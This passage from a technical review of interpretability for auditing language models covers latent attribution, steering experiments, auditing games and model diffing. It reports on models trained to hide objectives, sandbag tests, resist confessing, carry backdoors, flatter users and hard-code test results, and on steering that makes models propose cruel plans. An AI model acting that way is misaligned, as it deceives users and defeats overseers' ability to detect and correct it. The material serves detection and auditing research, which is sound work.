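Steering with every latent would avoid the problem but take too long. Vetter and colleagues needed three to five hours to test one latent at one strength on Gemma 3 27B. At four hours each, testing all 262,144 latents in its dictionary one after another would take about 120 years. A developer therefore needs a quick estimate of each latent's effect to decide which ones to steer with.

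### Deriving the attribution score

Dupre la Tour and Mossing get this estimate from mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activation at a middle layer on token $t$ of a prompt, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $L$ be the log-loss of one particular answer, which is higher when the model is less likely to give that answer. Write $\tilde{a}_{t,i}$ for the activation after mean ablation, which sets its component along $d_i$ to the average. The ablation changes the loss by

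$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\tilde{a}_{t,i}) - L(a_t)$$

If the loss rises, the latent was making the answer more likely. Measuring this exactly requires a separate run of the model for every latent.

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids those runs. Over a short distance, a curve stays close to its tangent, so the change in the loss is roughly its slope times the distance moved. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$, the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$. Ablation moves the component from $a_t \cdot d_i$ to $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, a distance of $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the two gives the attribution score:

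$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

The score is the negative of the gradient along the latent's direction, multiplied by how far the activation along that direction exceeds its average. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g_t$ for every token, and computing each latent's score then takes only two dot products.

Take two latents on one token of a prompt:

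| | Gradient along the direction | Activation above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | −0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Latent B | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Per unit of activation, B lowers the loss five times as much as A, so B would be better for pushing the model towards this answer. But B was barely more active than usual, and A contributed more to the answer. If the estimates are right, ablating A would multiply the answer's probability by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, while ablating B would multiply it by about 0.90. Because the score is meant to explain what the model did, Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing it on answers the model itself produced.

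A high score may still have nothing to do with the fault, since A might represent the topic of the question and make any answer on that topic more likely. The researchers therefore sample two answers to the same prompt, one with the fault and one without, and subtract the scores. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, because the prompt comes before the answer, so only the gradients differ:

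$$\delta^{\text{bad}}_{i,t} - \delta^{\text{good}}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{\text{bad}}_t - g^{\text{good}}_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

If A's gradient for the good answer is also −0.2, the difference is zero. If it is +0.1, meaning that A makes the good answer less likely, the difference is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The researchers average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers, then rank the latents by the result.

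The formula averages over only the prompt, so it misses a latent that becomes active only after the model has started writing. It also uses only each latent's decoder direction, so latents with similar directions get similar scores, even if the dictionary's encoder would have left one of them inactive.

### When the estimate fails

The approximation is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. Suppose the loss falls along an S-shaped curve as the latent's activation $z$ rises, $L(z) = 2(1 - \sigma(z))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The average activation is 0 and the actual one is 6, where the curve is almost flat. The gradient there is about −0.005, so the attribution score is only 0.03, but ablating the latent would raise the loss by almost 1.0. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, a gradient near zero gives a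 low score however much the activation matters.

The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over $K$ points between the average and the actual activation:

$$\delta^{\text{IG}}_{i,t} = -\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_t^{(k)} \cdot d_i\Big)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t^{(k)}$ is the gradient after moving the activation to the $k$-th point. With ten points, the estimate in the example rises from 0.03 to about 0.85. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also used ten points for SAE latents, but with zero instead of the average as the baseline. The method requires new gradients at every point, so it is best suited to a shortlist.

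How much the error matters depends on what the researcher ablates. Many studies use the same approximation on whole model components, replacing an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects, with an R² of 0.27. SAE latents have given better results. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that the estimates were generally quite good, though sometimes too low, and that integrated gradients improved them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and measured effects for about 2,500 latents at each of two layers in GPT-2 Small and found correlations above 0.999. Removing one latent usually changes an activation only slightly, which may be why the tangent works well. But the GPT-2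 Small test involved predicting a single name, and it isn't clear that the accuracy carries over to whole answers from a much larger model.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of the rest of the network, and correct it with the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{\top} H s$$

where $s$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The correction costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. It cut the remaining error for the GPT-2 latents by more than 80%. The size of the second term relative to the first also indicates which estimates to distrust. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by the first-order estimate. Its second term was 1.3 times the first, far above the warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved it up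 to 12th. If the step is too long, however, a single correction can overshoot. In one test on Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and splitting the step into five parts brought the error down to 18%.

Averaging over many prompts may not remove the errors, because the estimate for a given component tends to err in the same direction on every prompt of a task, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They measured the true effects on a few prompts and corrected for the typical error, which cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on a factual recall task. They tested attention heads and neurons, not SAE latents, but a developer could apply the same correction to a shortlist of latents.

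### Two case studies at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied attribution to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many were obviously related to the fault. The vocabulary tokens closest to their directions included "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

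The researchers then steered with each latent, weakening it in the misaligned model and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and its latents had a larger average effect.

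In the second case study, which is closer to GPT-4o's sycophancy, the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Attribution again found more effective latents than activation difference did from 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, which changes many latents for reasons unrelated to the fault.

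The latent that the researchers named "provocative" ranked first by attribution in both studies. Of all the latents tested, it was also the most effective at steering a well-behaved model towards either fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call the overlap surprising and do not explain it. The latent may control how extreme an answer is. Its top tokens include "embrace", "utterly" and the start of "unequivocal" as well as "outrage" and "evil", so strengthening it might turn mild agreement into enthusiastic endorsement and a neutral answer into a violent one. If so, suppressing it might also remove some justified emphasis from the model's answers.

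The ranking step needs only one model, so developers can use it when no clean earlier version exists or when the earlier version differs in too many ways for a useful comparison. They need prompts on which the model shows the fault only some of the time, and a way to separate the faulty answers from the rest, so somebody must already have noticed the fault. Attribution could have helped OpenAI explain GPT-4o's flattery after users complained, but it would not have revealed the flattery to a team that wasn't looking for it.

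### Steering four open models

Vetter and colleagues chose candidate latents by activation shift and label, without using attribution, and published the steering results for each latent. They strengthened each candidate in well-behaved models and sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For each latent, they reported the highest misalignment rate at any strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

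| Model | Candidates | Induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers, steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

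The strongest Gemma 3 latent activates on attempts to switch the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. When the researchers strengthened it, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that these were hypothetical. Other latents produced different kinds of misalignment. One in Gemma 2 made the model declare "One world, one people, all worshipping me", and another made it moralise about the proper roles of men and women.

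Only a fifth of the candidates worked, and the size of a latent's shift did not correlate with its steering effect. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in all three fields of harmful advice, and steering with it produced 10% misaligned answers. A latent for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th, and steering with it produced about 36%. A developer who tests only the first few candidates could therefore miss one with a stronger effect. Shift may still be useful for drawing up a shortlist, since the test covered only latents that had reached the top 200 in at least one field.

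As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random latents per model, drawn from the same 200 that had shifted most. The best rates for these random latents averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2 (4.6% for the candidates), 0.06% in Llama (2.2%) and 0.20% in Qwen (3.3%). Since both groups had shifted, the labels must add information beyond the shift. The comparison slightly favours the candidates, because the researchers tried extra strengths on promising ones. They report no such control for Gemma 3, which had the 62% result.

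Using random latents as the control also doesn't rule out that strengthening almost any direction related to villains could make a model talk like a villain, whether or not fine-tuning had used that direction. Some results suggest this. Strengthening a Gemma 3 latent for advocating lethal force made 12.5% of answers misaligned, yet that latent ranked only 4,063rd among those that rose after medical training, and it fell after security training. A stricter control would be to steer with latents that have equally sinister labels but did not shift during fine-tuning.

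### Latents that induce a fault but do not suppress it

Vetter and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by subtracting each successful latent from the misaligned models. If a latent caused the fault, subtracting it should have removed the fault. The results varied widely, as four of the latents show. The last three columns give the percentage of misaligned answers from models trained on each kind of harmful advice.

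| | Induced when strengthened | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no steering | – | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 5.4 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| AI colonisation briefing | 4.4 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no steering | – | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 9.6 |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

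The two Gemma 2 latents induced misalignment equally well, but only one could remove it. Of the nine Gemma 3 latents that induced misalignment, the weakest was among the best at suppressing it. All the Gemma 3 rates were measured within the 10% limit on incoherent answers, whereas for five of the six steered Gemma 2 rates, 13% to 17% of answers were incoherent.

These results make more sense if we separate sufficiency from necessity. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient for a behaviour if activating it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. A lamp wired to two parallel switches lights when either is on, so each switch is sufficient and neither is necessary. Similarly, a model trained on bad legal advice might depend on several latents, or on a different latent from the one the developer found. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues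 (2026) conclude in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful steering identifies a "control handle". Developers need further evidence to show that the model normally uses this handle to produce the behaviour.

Suppressing a latent can reduce a fault without showing that the latent caused it. Subtracting a large multiple of its direction can push the activation far below its normal level, which may drive the model towards the opposite behaviour instead of just removing a cause. Strengthening latents whose activation had fallen during harmful training worked about as well as suppression. Strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment in the medically trained Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%, but this does not establish that a lack of politeness caused the fault. Ablation tests necessity more cleanly because it takes the latent only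 to zero or to its average.

### Standards for a causal claim

Published claims often go further than the experiments behind them. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. They want researchers to state these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

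Controls can overturn a result that looked secure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined whether models that explain their own decisions use the cue that influenced them. In the main analysis of three models, every apparent sign of causal use failed its matching control. A later experiment passed on one measure in one model, but it compared interventions of unequal size, which weakens the result.

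For a developer who suspects a particular latent, these studies suggest the following checks:

- **Steer both ways.** Strengthen the latent in a well-behaved model and weaken it in the faulty one, then ablate it as well. If it only induces the fault, describe it as a way to produce the behaviour and keep looking for the cause.
- **Use random controls.** Steer with random latents from the same ranking, in both directions, with vectors of the same length and the same number of strengths. Add some latents with similar labels that did not change in training.
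- **Set a coherence limit.** Fix the highest acceptable share of garbled answers in advance, for example 10%, and report the actual share next to every result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, also recommend measuring general ability before and after, and checking that the target behaviour changes more than related ones do.
- **Hold out some prompts.** Choose the latent and its strength on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. Vetter and colleagues chose each latent's best strength from the same eight questions they used to report its effect, which tends to inflate the figure. Thirty answers to one question also carry less information than answers to 30 different questions.
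- **Use a second grader.** Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and on whether borderline scores counted. A second model should grade the same answers, and a person should check a sample. If the ranking of latents changes with the grader, the evidence is too weak to single out one of them.

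## Does a sparse dictionary find more than simpler tools?

Steering and ablation can test a suspected cause of a fault only after somebody has noticed the fault. Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder, and OpenAI needed to do this before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. An auditor can look for such faults with a sparse dictionary, but can also talk to the model, search its training data, compare its answers with an earlier version's, or subtract one version's activations from the other's. A dictionary is worth the extra work only if it finds something these simpler methods miss.

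### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a secret fault and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAEs helped by letting auditors inspect which latents were active. But the auditors also had several other techniques, so their success does not show how much the SAEs added.

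Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts at the same game. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an agent using the interpretability tools came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model.

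Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were both key to winning. This is some of the better evidence that reading a model's internals helps an audit. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. Outside auditors would also rarely have the training data that semantic search needs. Another Anthropic agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

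Another game concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten model organisms and one team of auditors. SAEs showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using SAEs. Picking out the relevant latent from thousands is much easier when you already know what it should represent.

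### Fifty-six models and twelve extra tools

One game with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most answers. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving uncritical praise only to Anthropic researchers, need a particular context.

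The four versions of each behaviour differ in their training. Two learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess. For one model in each pair, it used only examples of evasive answers, and for the other it used KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. In their summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession and about 2% after KTO.

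The auditor was an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Text completion gives it raw text without chat formatting, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. The agent used these tools poorly by itself. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The researchers then added what they call scaffolding, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts for each tool and returns all the results.

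| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into scores for the next token, provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. On document-trained models without KTO, the five tools that use internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the KTO models, they did worse than chat alone by three to four percentage points. The hardest targets were the KTO models that had learned from conversations,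 where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The SAE did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs on a document-trained version. With the SAE it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles raised the count to 14, and scaffolded text completion and prefilling to 15. The researchers also picked this case out of many, so some of the SAE's gain may be luck.

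Useful latents did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE found a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same latents.

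The design of the SAE tool may also have limited its performance. The tool ran each model on 50 general prompts, used a language model to discard tokens whose latents shared no theme, and listed the 50 most active latents on each remaining token. It did not subtract the latents' activity in the original Llama, which would have removed many irrelevant latents from the list. AuditBench therefore tests a dictionary as an aid to interpreting a single model, and is weak evidence about ranking latents by how much their activity changed, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

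Despite the poor results for SAEs, another tool that reads activations has done well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents equipped with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, beat baselines on a separate auditing benchmark.

AuditBench includes two faults that resemble GPT-4o's sycophancy: flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. Using chat alone, the agent reliably found the flattery but identified the deference in only 17 of 64 runs. With Petri's transcripts, which come from longer conversations, it identified the deference in 41. An auditor with no access to GPT-4o's internals might therefore have noticed the sycophancy if it had held conversations of several turns and not only run fixed tests.

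### Comparing what two models write

An auditor who talks to only one model has to judge which behaviour is unusual. Giving two versions of the model the same prompts makes that easier, because ordinary behaviour appears in both. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods for finding differences between the versions' answers. Both methods need only those answers, so they also work on closed models.

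In the first method, a language model reads both models' answers to each prompt and lists the differences. Software clusters similar differences, and a language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "one model gives more harmful advice". The second method passes the answers through a third model, called the reader, which has its own SAE as the sparse dictionary. It finds the SAE latents whose activation frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and a language model turns those latents into hypotheses.

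The researchers generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and checked them on 500 others. For each pair of answers, a language model judged whether the hypothesis $h$ applied and, if so, whether it pointed to the right model. They computed two scores:

$$f(h) = \frac{\text{pairs to which } h \text{ applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{\text{pairs for which } h \text{ picks the right model}}{\text{pairs to which } h \text{ applies}}$$

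Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one number, the difference in how often each model shows the behaviour, which equals $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$. Hypotheses with very different frequency and accuracy can get the same score. A hypothesis that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time scores 0.10, and so does one that applies to a tenth of the pairs and is always right. The second is much more useful for tracking down a rare fault.

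Hypotheses from the SAE and the output reader had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons. On Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found that the model promoted harmful actions. One hypothesis about harmful advice was always right but applied to only 3.4% of pairs (17 of 500). Only the output reader detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. It also detected that the model made up facts. The SAE was better at finding patterns specific to finance, such as promoting aggressive growth strategies.

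The second comparison used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted differences. Both methods found that a preview version used more tables, and the researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The output reader described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which models use to write tables in plain text. Throughout, the output reader's hypotheses were more abstract than the SAE's, which were closer to particular words and symbols. For a fault like sycophancy, the abstract description is probably more useful, because someone still has to interpret a rise in certain words of praise.

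Both methods failed on the third pair, in which the fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B assumed that its user was a woman. They found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetition. The researchers later found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to. Comparing the answers therefore could not have revealed the assumption, but the researchers think a method with access to the model's internals might have.

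These comparisons do not test that possibility, because the SAE was applied to the reader model's activations on finished text. Its latents therefore describe the text rather than the computation that produced it. An assumption encoded in Gemma but never expressed in its text would not appear in the reader's activations. The result suggests that a dictionary is no better than a good language model at analysing text, but it does not show what a dictionary would find in the suspect model's own activations.

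### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

If an auditor has the weights of both versions, subtracting their activations can already reveal a lot without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes how. The researchers ran 10,000 random pretraining texts through the original and fine-tuned models, took the activations at a middle layer, and averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens:

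$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation on token $j$ of text $n$, and $N$ is 10,000. To interpret the average, they inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also used the average to steer the fine-tuned model's responses to unrelated requests. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model mentioned cats. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments".

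The averaging works because fine-tuning adds nearly the same offset to the activations on every text. Suppose the offset has length 0.1 and the rest of the difference varies randomly from text to text, with a typical length of 1. On a single text, the random part hides the offset. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000) to about 0.01, so the offset is now ten times as large. If fine-tuning changed the activations only when a trigger was present, the offset on random text would be zero and averaging would not reveal the change.

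The researchers tested 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent that received the tokens and steered answers did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. But the agent could identify the subject of the training without finding the fault. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, it concluded that the fine-tuning concerned technical culinary instruction but missed the false claims, and it scored three out of five.

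The researchers suspect overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that theme whatever the input. Removing the offset made the fine-tuned model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts.

This makes many model organisms too easy to diagnose. An ordinary commercial update covers many subjects, so it leaves no single theme in the activations on every text. The concern applies to dictionaries too, because researchers have tested them mostly on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms, including the versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice. On such models, a dictionary may mostly recover what a plain average already shows, which would explain why Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder did no better than this subtraction.

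In the researchers' tests, mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the offset, but it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a weaker behaviour should also be harder to find.

Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms of about 1 billion parameters each, using three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing the quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Adding unrelated data is therefore not a dependable way to make a model organism realistic.

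Two other changes in training had clearer effects. Models were usually among the hardest to diagnose when the researchers built the quirk into the preference data from the model's original post-training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also trained fresh models on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. This may be because the first model expresses the quirk in its normal style, so the copy doesn't learn from the unnatural text that makes ordinary model organisms stand out.

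Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. Comparing a model with its original version generally helped the oracles and the logit lens, which supports model diffing but not SAEs in particular. The models were small and the quirks were simple, so larger models may give different results.

Tools without dictionaries are also improving. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, a 2026 method called Diff Mining is better than the best earlier diffing methods at picking out tokens that indicate the subject a model was fine-tuned on. It also found more than a third of the biases planted in models, without any prompts aimed at them.

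### Whether neurons are enough

Researchers began training dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. In late 2026, several groups argued that this judgement was wrong, or at least no longer holds for current models. If they are right, an auditor may be able to read the model's own neurons without training a dictionary.

A neuron and a latent do similar things. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

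$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact and doesn't depend on a random seed. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so an auditor can compare each neuron with its earlier self without training anything.

In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

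$$a_i(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's input weights. The first term acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. A neuron can therefore add its vector on some inputs and subtract it on others, and researchers describe these two cases separately.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3 32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the change. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, because the tool looked only at the text before each token. In many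 of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for a weak activation.

Goodfire's more systematic follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the model raised the language modelling loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron.

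A neuron description that is right 95% of the time would still produce many false alarms in a search. If the neuron is strongly active on one passage in 1,000, and the description is equally accurate on active and inactive passages, then out of 100,000 passages the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000. Labels for latents have the same problem.

Other work supports the case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace the computations behind a model's outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking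 program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons for safety work on open models. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

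To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Their model organisms had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or preferences learned through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did. They located neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This fits Galichin and colleagues' finding, from dictionaries, that chat training mainly changed when old features are active.

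They also examined unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Looking at the neurons helped show how these methods worked. A lower score on a test of the knowledge could not have shown this.

Supporters of learned dictionaries can point to two possible advantages over examining individual neurons. First, an SAE trained on the residual stream can capture contributions from attention as well as from MLP neurons. Second, a dictionary can gather a change that many neurons share. Suppose that after harmful training, 400 neurons each add 0.01 more along a "toxic persona" direction, and that each neuron's contribution normally varies by 0.1 between prompts. The change in each neuron is a tenth of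 its normal variation and would be easy to miss. But if the neurons vary independently, the total change along the direction is 4, twice the total variation of 0.1 × √400 = 2, so a latent for that direction would show the change much more clearly.

It is also unclear how much weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues find that their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, but a subtle fault could depend on many weak activations. A similar objection applies to dictionaries, because they don't fully reconstruct a model's activations. Shone and Dunlap tested their auditing methods on model organisms, so the methods may have benefited from the same readable traces that make such models easy for other tools to audit. The fairest comparison would be a blind audit of models that are not narrowly fine-tuned, in which otherwise identical agents receive either neurons or latents.

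Neurons can be compared without training a dictionary. For a developer who has no suitable dictionary, comparing neurons before and after the model's training is a reasonable first look inside the model.

### Detecting a known concept

The evidence against SAEs is clearest when the auditor already knows what to look for. The standard tool is then a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled property, such as harmful intent. An SAE probe takes the strengths of the SAE's latents as input instead of raw activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAE probes. In December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards solving practical safety problems directly.

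In Goodfire's commercial work, too, classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell.

The mathematics suggests one reason. An activation is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and a remainder $\varepsilon$, so $x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \varepsilon$. A linear probe with weights $w$ therefore computes

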